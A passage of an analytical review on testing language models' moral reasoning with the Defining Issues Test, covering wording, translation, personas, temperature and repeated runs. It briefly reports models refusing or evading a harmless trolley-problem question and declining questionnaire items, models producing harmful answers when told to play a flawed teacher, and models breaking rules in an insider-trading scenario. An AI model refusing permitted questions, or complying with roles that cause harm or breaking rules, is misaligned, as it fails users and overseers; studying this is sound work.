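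The original prompt assumed that the model knew the trolley problem and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o said yes in 14 of 100 runs, though the same prompt had got a yes in 30 per cent of runs nine days earlier. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, GPT-4o said yes in 99 of 100 runs. Under the original wording, 69 per cent of its answers were refusals or reached no clear conclusion. Himmelreich attributes these answers to safety training, which makes the model cautious about giving advice.

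That can't be the whole explanation. In another prompt, Himmelreich described the scenario in full instead of just naming it, and kept the question "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o then said yes every time. So the request for advice stopped the model from answering only when the prompt left out the story. Rewording had no effect on GPT-4o in the footbridge version, where saving the five means pushing a man to his death. It never said yes to any of the four prompts.

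A jump from 14 to 99 per cent is weak evidence about moral stage, because a bare "yes" contains no reason to score. The P score doesn't depend on the chosen action either. A refusal is missing data, not evidence of a low stage.

Khandelwal and colleagues' results, which the next part describes in full, show that verdicts and stages do not always correspond. All the models agreed, in every language, that the shop manager should hire the minority applicant, but their rankings on that dilemma gave most weight to personal-interest statements. GPT-4's verdicts differed from its English ones more in Russian than in any other language, but its P scores in Russian and English were less than 3 points apart.

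Newer models are also sensitive to a question's wording. Huang asked models whether they approved of an action and, in separate conversations, whether they opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning off, tended to say "no" to both. Numerical ratings of the same actions varied much less with the wording. If this applies to the DIT, a model's ratings of the 12 statements may be more stable than its other answers, which would help stabilize the N2 score but not the P score.

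### Nine dilemmas in six languages

The main study of translation is Khandelwal and colleagues (2024). It tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat 70B, so its scores don't describe current models.

The team machine-translated the nine dilemmas from English into Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi, Swahili and Arabic. Native speakers of every language except Arabic suggested stylistic changes to only one or two words per dilemma. The team also translated the dilemmas back into English to check whether the meaning had changed. They reused the scheme of 48 reordered prompts per dilemma for each language, translated the answers into English, and extracted the rankings.

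Arabic had to be dropped because ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat ran out of space before finishing their answers. Hindi also exceeded Llama2-Chat's limit because it takes up much more space than English. The table gives the remaining P scores, first for the whole test and then for the Heinz dilemma alone.

| Language | GPT-4, all | ChatGPT, all | Llama2-Chat, all | GPT-4, Heinz | ChatGPT, Heinz | Llama2-Chat, Heinz |
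|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.68 | 48.09 | 48.90 | 64.00 | 45.74 | 46.47 |
| Spanish | 54.12 | 51.18 | 40.72 | 60.31 | 35.74 | 27.42 |
| Russian | 53.27 | 42.27 | 40.62 | 37.93 | 34.05 | 19.31 |
| Chinese | 49.44 | 45.26 | 36.24 | 34.29 | 30.73 | 27.08 |
| Swahili | 47.43 | 39.12 | 30.25 | 40.27 | 28.95 | 22.56 |
| Hindi | 42.39 | 25.63 | – | 27.03 | 20.00 | – |
| Random baseline | 30.56 | 30.56 | 30.56 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 |

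GPT-4 scored 13 points lower in Hindi than in English, about the distance between two bands of human scores. On the Heinz dilemma alone, it scored 37 points lower in Hindi, almost at the baseline. Llama2-Chat in Swahili and ChatGPT in Hindi scored no better than chance. But ChatGPT scored slightly higher in Spanish than in English.

For each dilemma, the team compared the English scores with those in every other language, using the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. The Heinz dilemma had the largest number of significant differences, followed by the school newspaper dilemma. The team reported none for the hiring and prisoner dilemmas. GPT-4's scores also showed none for the stories about the vegetarian neighbourhood and the country with clean energy.

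These tests probably overstate how certain the differences are. With about 125 comparisons and a 5 per cent threshold, about six would come out significant by chance. The 48 prompts also share eight statement orders, so their scores are not 48 independent observations. Neither problem can explain a fall of 37 points, but both cast doubt on the smaller differences.

The only later comparison of DIT scores by language seems to be in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), which uses Khandelwal and colleagues' prompt structure. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese. This 6-point gap is the same size as GPT-4's between the two languages. But both scores are close to the usual random baseline, so they may be weak evidence about the model's moral reasoning in either language.

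### Why the scores fell

Poor command of the language is the simplest explanation. A model that can't follow the statements will choose more or less at random, and its score will move towards the baseline. Llama2-Chat sometimes answered Swahili and even Chinese prompts in English, which suggests that it had difficulty with those languages. But GPT-4 and ChatGPT both scored lower in Hindi than in Swahili, although models usually have more Hindi text to learn from. GPT-4 also scored 66.59 in Hindi on the dilemma about credit for a research paper, slightly more than in English and twice the baseline. Its Hindi was clearly good enough for that dilemma, so poor Hindi can't easily account for its near-random score on Heinz.

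*Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, tests comprehension more directly. The team gave the same three models a dilemma and a policy for resolving it, such as putting loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality. Each policy implied a correct verdict. The models followed the policies worst in Hindi and Swahili, and best in English and Russian. This supports the comprehension explanation for Hindi and Swahili, and makes poor comprehension an unlikely reason for GPT-4's unusual verdicts in Russian. However, the failures varied with the dilemma, so the team concluded that the models also had different moral leanings in different languages.

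The translations are harder to rule out as a cause. The native speakers confirmed the meaning, but a statement can keep its meaning and still become clearer, clumsier or more solemn, which could change how often a model picks it. The usual safeguard is to give the translated test to human speakers and see whether they score as expected. Khandelwal and colleagues didn't do this, so they have no scores from Hindi speakers to compare with a model's Hindi score of 42.

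Lost answers affected at least one published figure. ChatGPT has no Hindi score for the prisoner dilemma, and its overall Hindi score of 25.63 counts that dilemma as zero, because it is the sum of the other eight scores divided by nine. Dividing by eight gives 28.8, which is still below the baseline of 31.25 for those eight dilemmas. ChatGPT scored 51.5 on the same eight in English, so the correction barely changes the size of the fall from English to Hindi.

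The eight remaining Hindi averages also seem to come from far fewer than 48 answers each. Each answer scores a multiple of ten, and three of the averages (44.00, 31.11 and 35.56) are impossible with 48 such scores. The other five are exact multiples of ten, which is likely only if there were very few answers or nearly all of them were alike. ChatGPT's English averages, by contrast, fit 46 to 48 answers per dilemma. If the prompts that produced usable Hindi answers differed from those that didn't, part of the fall comes from leaving out the unusable answers.

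Models' verdicts may vary by language because text in each language reflects the values of the people who write in it. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the different verdicts in Russian, since Russia is far from the English-speaking countries on a map of cultures based on the World Values Survey. But China is close to Russia on that map, and the models' Chinese and Russian verdicts differed significantly. The team explain this by proposing a dividing line between the two countries, which is a lot to infer from so few languages. The P scores fit the idea even less well, because GPT-4's Russian score was close to its English one.

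What looks like a cultural value may also come from the developer's training. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares how acceptable DeepSeek and four Western models found various behaviours. In Mandarin, DeepSeek was stricter than the others about institutional scenarios (2.36 against 2.84) but more lenient about personal ones (2.12 against 1.79). In English, the difference over institutions was much smaller. The study concludes that content moderation in the Mandarin training fits this pattern better than a general outlook absorbed from the language. A second experiment reproduced the strictness, but the leniency mostly disappeared. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that the model's Chinese answers to the DIT often referred to China and its policies, which could reflect the language, the moderation or both.

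### Familiar stories and new ones

Most of the published commentary on Heinz is presumably in English. A model that had learned from it might do well on Heinz in English and worse in Hindi, even if it understood both versions. Khandelwal and colleagues' scores allow a rough check, because five of the nine stories come from the DIT and the other four were new in 2023. These are GPT-4's average P scores for the two groups:

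| Language | Five DIT stories | Four new stories |
|---|---|---|
| English | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Spanish | 49.8 | 59.5 |
| Russian | 48.2 | 59.6 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 56.1 |
| Swahili | 42.9 | 53.0 |
| Hindi | 35.2 | 51.4 |

Translation lowered GPT-4's score on the DIT stories in every language, by 6 to 20 points. On the new stories, its score stayed within about 4 points of its English score and rose slightly in three languages. One would expect this difference if familiarity with the DIT stories had helped GPT-4 in English.

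This is limited evidence, because the other two models don't show the same pattern. Llama2-Chat lost at least as much on the new stories as on the old ones. In English, GPT-4 scored no higher on the old stories than on the new ones, and it scored near chance on the prisoner dilemma, which is one of the old stories. The two groups of stories also differ in ways other than age. The new ones have modern settings, some Indian characters and an untested scoring key, and their statements may be easier to translate.

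Studies of written answers have the same difficulty. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* uses six well-known dilemmas, including Heinz, the trolley problem and an overcrowded lifeboat, and reports average stages between 5.28 and 5.61 for all six. Models could reach similarly high stages on all six by reasoning well or by repeating what they had read about famous cases, and there is no way to tell which without unfamiliar stories in the test.

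A better comparison would pair each classic story with a new one about the same conflict, such as a theft that might save a life, and match their statements one for one. Kilov and colleagues' method can generate thousands of unfamiliar cases. For the DIT, each case would also need 12 statements and a scoring key that researchers had tested on people.

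## Assigning a persona

Assigning a persona changes who is supposed to be taking the test, whereas reordering, rewording and translation change the test itself. The persona is usually one line at the top of the prompt, and the dilemma and statements stay the same. There are at least three kinds of persona, and a change in the score means something different for each.

| Kind of persona | Line added before the Heinz dilemma | What a change in the score may reflect |
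|---|---|---|
| Occupation | You are a teacher. | The duties and rules that the model associates with the job |
| Social or political identity | You are a retired farmer who votes conservative. | The model's associations with that group, including stereotypes |
| Level of maturity | You are ten years old. *Or:* Give only Stage 2 reasons. | Whether the model can reproduce less mature reasoning |

Suppose a model's P score drops from 55 to 15 when the prompt says "You are ten years old". The model has followed its instructions. If the score had stayed at 55, the model would have shown that it can't or won't play a child. An unchanged score can therefore be the wrong result under a persona, although it is the right one when a tester reorders the statements.

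Some personas have no obvious bearing on whether Heinz may steal a drug. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which gives models a questionnaire on moral values, includes the persona "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". If that persona moved a model's P score by 20 points, it would be fair to count the change as error, much like an effect of statement order.

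### Default score and range

A model's default score is its score when the prompt assigns no persona. Its range is the difference between the lowest and highest scores a tester can get by assigning personas. Two models with the same default can have very different ranges. For example, both could score 55 by default, but one might stay between 50 and 60 under every persona while the other goes from 5 to 90.

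A wide range of scores across personas isn't necessarily a defect, because an adult who understands Stage 5 arguments can usually imitate a child's reasons too. The range also depends partly on how many personas the tester tries. Adding one can widen the range but can't narrow it, so a study with 100 personas will tend to report a wider range than a study with five. The standard deviation of the scores across a published list of personas is easier to compare between studies.

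Instructions to reason at a given stage are an extreme case. On the six stories of the original DIT, the average P score can be anything from 0 to 95. A prompt that says "Put appeals to universal principles first" gives away much of the scoring key, and a model that can tell which statements fit should score near the top. The result would show that the model can recognise Stage 6 statements, and little about whether it would favour them unprompted. (The section on written answers covers a milder version, which casts the model as a moral philosopher.)

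The relevant score depends on what it is used for. A company that sells a tutoring chatbot will already have given it a persona, so the score under the company's instructions is more informative than the default score. Neither score is enough to support a claim such as "this model reasons at a post-conventional level", because such a claim implies that the model reasons at that level in any role.

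### Fourteen models in the role of a teacher

No one appears to have published DIT scores for language models under political, age or cultural personas. The nearest work on stage scores assigns models an occupation and uses written answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *EMNLP*) developed a framework for testing models in the role of educators and created 88 dilemmas that a teacher might face. They took five types of conflict from research on teachers and used GPT-4o to expand a set of hand-written examples, and experts then screened the results.

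| Conflict | Dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Caring for a student against formal rules, such as whether to give a second chance | 29 |
| Loyalty to colleagues against school norms | 18 |
| Parents' wishes against educational standards | 16 |
| Fair distribution against school standards | 13 |
| Confidentiality against school rules | 12 |

The prompt told each of 14 models to play a teacher and stay in the role, to respond as it would in real life, and to explain its choice. Nine raters, all with a doctorate or working towards one in a relevant field, read each answer and voted on its level. Pre-conventional answers scored 1, conventional ones 2 and post-conventional ones 3. A model's stage score is its average over the 88 dilemmas:

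$$\text{score} = 1\cdot p_1 + 2\cdot p_2 + 3\cdot p_3$$

where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the shares of answers at each level. If no answers are pre-conventional, a score of 2.75 means that three quarters are post-conventional. The team repeated the test in Chinese. These are ten of the 14 models, all now superseded:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, with extended reasoning | 2.81 | 2.90 |
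| Claude 3.7 | 2.77 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.75 | 2.64 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.74 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3-235B, without extended reasoning | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.00 | 2.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.00 | 2.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.99 | 2.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.97 | 2.92 |

We can't tell from these figures how the teacher role affected the scores, because the team never gave the models the dilemmas without it. Teachers are expected to uphold school rules, so the role might move answers towards Stage 4. It might also raise the scores if the model draws on professional codes that cover fairness and students' rights. A second set of 88 answers per model, with the first line deleted, would have shown the role's effect.

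The study's 100 human teachers can't provide the missing comparison either, because they took personality questionnaires but never saw the dilemmas. On those questionnaires, the models in the teacher role scored as more honest and humble, and less emotional, than the human teachers. Jiang and colleagues describe this as an idealised teacher. If the same holds for the dilemmas, a stage score in this role reflects a stereotype of the profession.

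Some of the scores are odd. In English, five models scored almost exactly 2, which means the raters placed nearly all of the models' answers at the conventional level. In Chinese, the same five scored between 2.84 and 2.93, so nearly all of their answers were rated post-conventional. The team attribute such gains to the cultural norms in the training data, since the models come from Chinese developers. But Qwen2.5-32B hardly changed between languages, while the smaller and larger models of the same series both gained almost a full level. A shared cultural background can't easily explain that, and a difference in how the team produced or rated the English answers seems at least as likely. The scores of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning are also identical in English and Chinese on all five types of conflict, which may be a copying error.

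The team also conclude that models built for extended reasoning reach higher stages, and report a p-value of .018 for a comparison of seven such models with seven others. The same test on the 14 published English scores gives a p-value of about .3. The comparison within Qwen3-235B is better controlled, since only the reasoning mode changes. Its gain of 0.13 is equivalent to about 11 answers out of 88. Changing the temperature made little difference to the scores, as the next section describes.

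### What counts as post-conventional in a classroom

The nine raters agreed well (Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was .80). However, their guidelines summarise Stage 5 with the example "We must make exceptions if fairness demands it," and many of the dilemmas are about whether to make an exception. For example, a student might hand in an essay late because her mother is ill. A teacher who accepts it because the girl would be heartbroken gives a Stage 3 reason. A teacher who accepts it because deadlines exist to treat students equally, and her circumstances weren't equal, is closer to Stage 5. Both teachers bend the rule in the name of fairness, so a rater in a hurry could put both at the top level.

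Rest's group would also have had doubts about the choice of dilemmas, because many of the teacher dilemmas concern personal relations. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) distinguish "macromorality", which concerns a society's laws and institutions, from "micromorality", which concerns how people treat those they deal with face to face. They think Kohlberg's theory is most useful for macromorality. They write that people admire loyalty and devotion to particular others in personal relations, but impartiality in law and policy.

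One of the study's main findings is that the models scored lower on dilemmas about confidentiality and caring for students than on those about distribution and parents' wishes. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in emotional reasoning, but it may instead reflect the dilemmas themselves. A dilemma about a distressed student invites reasons about relationships, which Kohlberg's scheme places at Stage 3 however thoughtful they are. The stage score would then depend on the situations that come with the persona as well as on the persona itself.

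The team also tested how far models will follow a role they might be expected to resist. They told each model to play a flawed teacher, such as an incompetent, offensive or lazy one, and then answer a student. Raters judged 92 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers harmful, compared with 13 per cent of Baichuan2-7B's. Claude 3.7 gave harmful answers every time as the incompetent teacher and never as the teacher who grants improper requests.

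These are rates of harmful answers, not stage scores, but they affect how to interpret the range of a model's scores across personas. To score low under a low-stage persona, a model must be able to produce low-stage reasoning and must comply with the role. A model with a narrow range may have firm moral priorities, or its developer may have trained it to refuse certain roles. Claude 3.7's results suggest that the same model can comply with one role and refuse another, so its range would depend on which roles the tester picked.

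### Variation within and between personas

If a model scores 60 as a nurse and 45 as a soldier, the gap may come from the personas, or the model may vary that much from one run to the next. A tester has to run each persona several times to tell these explanations apart.

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) assigned 100 personas to each of 15 models and gave them the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Its 30 questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5, measure how far someone's moral views rest on five concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model answered every question ten times per persona, which makes 30,000 answers per model. The questionnaire doesn't measure moral stages, so the results are indirect evidence about stage scores.

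Take a question about respect for authority. Over three runs, a model might answer 2, 2 and 3 as a nurse, and 5, 5 and 4 as a colonel. Within each persona the ratings vary by about half a point, while the two averages are 2.3 points apart. Costa and colleagues summarise the two kinds of variation as

$$\bar{\sigma} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}||\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sigma_{pq} \qquad\text{and}\qquad S = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q}\tau_q .$$

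Here $\sigma_{pq}$ is the standard deviation of the repeated ratings that persona $p$ gives to question $q$, and $\tau_q$ is the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings on that question. $|\mathcal{P}|$ and $|\mathcal{Q}|$ are the numbers of personas and questions. The team call $S$ "susceptibility" and $1/\bar{\sigma}$ "robustness". The table lists $\bar{\sigma}$, converted from robustness, so that both columns are in points on the rating scale.

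| Model | Within a persona | Between personas | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 1.04 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.23 | 0.71 | 3.1 |
| Grok 4 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 2.3 |

In all 15 models, changing the persona moved the ratings at least twice as much as chance did. The exact ratios depend on the temperature, which the team set at 0.1. This keeps chance variation low, and a higher setting would shrink the ratios. How consistently a model repeated its ratings (robustness) was almost unrelated to how much personas moved them (susceptibility), with a correlation of −.03 across models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave nearly the same rating every time it repeated a question in the same persona, yet personas moved its ratings about as much as they moved Grok 4's. Getting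 the same score on ten repeats of a test therefore doesn't show how much a persona would change it.

The team also suggest that robustness comes from the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and that susceptibility comes from the text the model first learned from. They found that the developer accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in robustness but has no clear effect on susceptibility. The explanation is plausible, but this evidence is indirect, because developers differ in both kinds of training and the study didn't compare any model before and after the later kind.

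Susceptibility measures how far the personas differ from one another. It doesn't measure how far they lie from the default, which needs a test with no persona. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024) builds such a baseline into its design, alongside randomly generated demographic personas and two questionnaires. Costa and colleagues also tested their models without a persona and picked out three of the 100 personas that gave very different profiles. Averaged over the models, the ratings were:

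| | Harm | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Persona 25 | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| Persona 75 | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Persona 86 | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

A model's default scores can also be hard to measure. Without a persona, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.00 on harm, less than half the usual figure. Its averages and standard errors are consistent with it rating only about two of the six questions on each concern, perhaps because it declined the rest. A persona allows a model to express opinions, and without one the tester may be measuring only the few questions the model answered. The same could happen on the DIT, where a model may say it can't decide what Heinz should do and decline to rank the statements.

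It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to the P score. A persona that makes a model rate everything one point higher changes all its questionnaire scores but not its ranking of DIT statements. A persona that favours authority, like number 25, would probably move Stage 4 statements about law up the list and so lower the P score. Costa and colleagues also asked each question in a separate prompt to avoid order effects, but a DIT respondent has to see all 12 statements to rank them. Each persona would therefore need several statement orders as well as several runs, to separate position bias from the persona's effect.

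### People who answer as someone else

Psychologists have also asked people to answer as someone else. In the 1983 study discussed earlier, Emler, Renwick and Malone had students take the DIT as themselves and then from another political standpoint. Conservative students raised their P scores by answering as a left-wing radical. If the P score measured the most advanced reasoning a person is capable of, nobody should be able to raise it by pretending. Emler and his colleagues took the result as support for their political interpretation of the score.

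Later work gave them some support. In *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, Markoulis (1989) tested the same idea in a different political culture. He had 75 politically active students and graduates complete a measure of moral reasoning from their own perspective and from a contrasting one, and he took the results to favour Emler's interpretation. *Morality vs. ideology* (2002), a paper on accounting ethics, reports an experiment with separate groups of people and also finds a political bias in the DIT.

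Deliberate faking gave a different result in Hau's *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*. Hau told Chinese junior high school students to answer as someone with high, or low, principles of justice would, and they couldn't fake the high principles. Hau took this as support for Kohlberg's view that a person's stage depends on what they can understand, not merely on what they prefer.

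The findings are compatible if the P score depends on both understanding and preference. A university student may understand an argument about social contracts and still rank law and order first. When asked to play a radical, that student knows which statements to rank higher. A 13-year-old who doesn't see the point of those statements can't pick them out, even when instructed to. The instruction to play a radical is also clearer, because radicals are a familiar type with known opinions, while a teenager learns little from "high principles of justice" about which of 12 cryptic statements to pick. But a student who picked whatever sounded rebellious would have gained less, because the test's anti-establishment statements earn no points.

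Rest's group denied that political identity can explain DIT scores or the findings based on them (Thoma and colleagues, 1999, *What does the DIT measure?*). Rest and colleagues (1997) defended the test more broadly, citing evidence such as scores that rise with age and education, and a link between scores and how well people understand moral concepts. The link with understanding would be hard to explain if the test measured only politics. Rising scores at college are weaker evidence, since students might also move to the left there.

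The human studies show at least that an ordinary DIT score isn't the highest a person can get. A conservative student's own score and the score the same student gets when answering as a radical are both real results, but they measure different things. If one line of instruction can shift people's scores this way, a similar shift in a model's score isn't proof that the test is broken.

The parallel also fails in other ways. Hau's students couldn't fake higher scores because they didn't understand the higher-stage reasoning, but that limit may barely apply to a language model trained on works of philosophy and psychology textbooks. We therefore learn less about a model from a high score under a persona than we would about a teenager. People also still have their own views when they stop pretending, and friends and colleagues could confirm them. Psychologists can therefore treat the honest answer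 as the person's score and the pretended one as an experiment. A model's default answer, however, comes from its assistant role, which the developer can revise.

A model may also keep acting in the role it was assigned. The students stopped playing radicals afterwards, whereas a chatbot with a teacher persona answers real students' questions in that role. A person's score while pretending predicts little about their later behaviour, but a model's score under a persona might predict its behaviour in that role better than its default score does. No study so far has compared the two scores as predictors.

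## Repeated runs, temperature and model updates

A model's P score can change from one run to the next even when the persona, the wording and the order of the statements stay the same. The model usually picks its words partly by chance, and its developer may have replaced it with a new version since the last run. To recognise the effect of a new version, a tester needs to know how much the old version's scores varied by chance.

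### How temperature works

Before writing each word, a language model gives every candidate word a number called a logit. The software turns these numbers into probabilities, using the temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of candidate $i$. Suppose a model is about to name the most important statement in the Heinz dilemma, and only two are in contention: a Stage 5 statement with a logit of 2.0 and a Stage 4 statement with a logit of 1.5. At temperature 1, the model picks the Stage 5 statement 62 per cent of the time and the Stage 4 statement 38 per cent. At 0.2, the same gap between the logits counts five times as much, and the split becomes 92 to 8. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the candidate with the highest logit.

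Now suppose that whichever statement loses takes second place. Each time the Stage 5 statement comes second instead of first, the score on a five-dilemma test falls by 2 points. If all five dilemmas had a near-tie like this one, the P score would behave as follows:

| Temperature | Stage 5 statement ranked first | Average P score compared with temperature 0 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
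| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 92% | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 62% | −3.8 | 2.2 |

Temperature can change the average score as well as the spread. At temperature 0, a model that is only slightly more likely to pick the Stage 5 statements than the others gets the same score as one that is far more likely to pick them. A tester who wants to know how a chatbot usually ranks the statements should therefore test it at the temperature it runs at in normal use.

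If the model discusses the dilemma before ranking the statements, chance can also affect the discussion. One different word may lead to a different argument and then to a different ranking.

### Variation at temperature 0

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who use models to rate words, warns that commercial models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt at temperature 0, though in theory they should. It reports that two runs usually correlate above .96.

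A common explanation is rounding. The servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can affect the order in which they add up long lists of rounded numbers. The logits then differ slightly from one run to the next. This makes no difference when one candidate word has a much higher logit than the rest, but it can change which word is chosen when two are nearly tied, and that word then influences the rest of the response.

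A correlation of .96 between two sets of word ratings doesn't mean that DIT scores would be as stable. The ratings can correlate highly even if many of them differ a little, because the words themselves differ so much. A P score depends on the exact order of four statements that may be close in importance, so small differences could change it.

### How much temperature changes moral answers

Jiang and colleagues' study of models in the role of a teacher comes closest to testing how temperature affects stage scores. The team repeated the 88 dilemmas at temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The largest change in an English score was GPT-4.1's, from 2.75 to 2.64 on the scale from 1 to 3, which is equivalent to about ten answers dropping one level. Its Chinese score stayed at 2.64 at every temperature. The team conclude that temperature has only a modest effect.

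Each model answered each dilemma only once per temperature, so the differences between temperatures include chance variation. If each of the 88 answers independently had a 75 per cent chance of being post-conventional, and was otherwise conventional, the average scores from five runs at the *same* temperature would typically span about 0.11. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect on the average, but it could not have detected a small one.

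Some topic scores also changed more than the overall averages. Between temperatures 0 and 0.5, Baichuan2-7B's English average fell only from 2.65 to 2.58. But its score on the 12 confidentiality dilemmas fell from 2.58 to 2.25, the equivalent of four answers dropping a level, while its score on fair distribution rose.

GLM-Z1-9B's Chinese scores look like an exception. The model scored 2.87 at temperature 0, 2.68 at the three middle settings and 2.90 at temperature 1. However, its scores at the middle settings match those of Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning on all five types of conflict, so they may be a copying error. Qwen3-235B's Chinese scores in that mode are identical at all five temperatures, which is very unlikely if the 88 answers at temperature 1 were newly generated.

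Costa and colleagues studied temperature more closely, though with a questionnaire on moral values. For five models in the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, they used the probability of each possible rating to calculate how much the ratings would vary at any temperature. They checked the calculations for the smallest models against 50 repeated answers at three temperatures, and the two agreed well. As the temperature rose, the models quickly became less consistent within a persona, while the differences between personas changed much less. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a score look steady without making it much less sensitive to the prompt.

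In some tasks, temperature changes what a model does on average. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested this with a published scenario about insider trading. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B did not break the rules at any temperature, while Mistral Small 3.2 broke them in 59 to 76 per cent of trials. The DeepSeek and Qwen models broke them roughly ten times as often at high temperatures as at low ones. Testing only at temperature 0 would have missed most of those violations.

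The same study ran the scenario six times at a fixed temperature, with 300 trials per run. The violation rate varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between runs, and lowering the temperature didn't reduce this. If those figures are the gap between the highest and lowest runs, much of the variation may come from the limited number of trials. With a true rate of 65 per cent, the highest and lowest of six runs of 300 independent trials would typically differ by 7 points. Rates of rule-breaking can't be converted into P scores, but these results are a reason to measure the variation between runs even at a low temperature.

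### A single run

Some published stage scores come from a single run. Han (2023), in *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, tested the free version of ChatGPT available in May 2023. He used the behavioral DIT, a simplified test with three dilemmas (Heinz, the school newspaper and the escaped prisoner) and eight questions on each. Each question offers a personal-interest reason, a maintaining-norms reason and a post-conventional reason. The P score is the percentage of the 24 questions on which the respondent picks the post-conventional reason.

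ChatGPT scored 45.83, which means it picked 11 post-conventional reasons. Han compared this with the scores of 1,596 undergraduates (mean 52.61, standard deviation 21.74) and found that ChatGPT was at the 40th percentile. Han suggested, with caveats, that its moral reasoning might be compatible with that of undergraduates.

Each answer on this test is worth 4.17 points. One more post-conventional choice would have put ChatGPT at the students' median of 50, and two more would have put it above their mean. A single run can't show whether ChatGPT would usually have made those choices. The standard deviation of 21.74 measures how much scores vary among students, so it can't be used to estimate how much ChatGPT's score would vary between runs.

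A single run also does little to rule out guessing. A respondent who guessed would average 33.3 on this test, but would pick 11 or more post-conventional reasons about one time in seven. Han also collected ChatGPT's written explanations, which fitted its choices and make pure guessing unlikely, but they don't make the score more precise.

Han's next experiment has a similar weakness. ChatGPT had said that the escaped prisoner's neighbour should report him. Han asked it to read Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* and reconsider the dilemma in light of it. ChatGPT then changed its verdict and gave post-conventional reasons. Han took this as a sign that it could apply moral lessons to a new case. He may well be right, but he didn't ask the question again without the letter. If ChatGPT sometimes changed its verdict anyway, the letter had less effect than the result suggests.

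### Ten runs of the DIT-2

The most direct evidence on repeated runs comes from *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, by Chua and a different Han. In the last week of August 2025, they ran the DIT-2 ten times on each of four chatbots, which are no longer current, using the same wording every time. One of the test's five stories is about a doctor and an overdose of painkiller, a subject that most models in the 2023 study wouldn't answer questions about. The researchers put the three questions for each story in separate prompts, so each run took 15 prompts and the study collected 600 responses in all.

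The table gives the mean of each score, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Chatbot | P score | Personal interest | Maintaining norms | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 63.0 (1.41) | 20.6 (1.14) | 16.4 (1.52) | 65.84 (1.47) |
| Claude 4.1 | 57.6 (1.14) | 22.4 (2.51) | 20.0 (2.00) | 58.71 (2.22) |
| ChatGPT 4o | 59.4 (2.88) | 18.8 (3.27) | 21.8 (3.42) | 57.94 (1.48) |
| ChatGPT 5 | 63.8 (1.30) | 14.8 (1.30) | 21.4 (2.07) | 64.25 (1.98) |

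The P scores varied little between runs. Even ChatGPT 4o's standard deviation of 2.88 is small compared with the 10 to 15 points between the midpoints of neighbouring human bands. Every run also received the same label, "Type 7", which is for respondents who clearly prefer post-conventional statements. That agreement adds little evidence of stability, because post-conventional statements received around 60 per cent of the weight and the other two groups about 20 per cent each, so a shift of a few points couldn't change which group was largest.

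To compare consistency, Han and Chua used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean:

| Chatbot | P score | Personal interest | Maintaining norms | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 2.24 | 5.53 | 9.25 | 2.23 |
| Claude 4.1 | 1.98 | 11.20 | 10.00 | 3.78 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 4.85 | 17.40 | 15.69 | 2.55 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.04 | 8.81 | 9.69 | 3.08 |

They call Claude 4 the most consistent chatbot and ChatGPT 4o the least. Claude 4 had the lowest coefficient on three of the four scores, but Claude 4.1 and ChatGPT 5 were slightly steadier on the P score. ChatGPT 4o was the second most consistent on N2, after Claude 4. The coefficient also makes low scores look less stable, because the same change in points is a larger share of a small mean.

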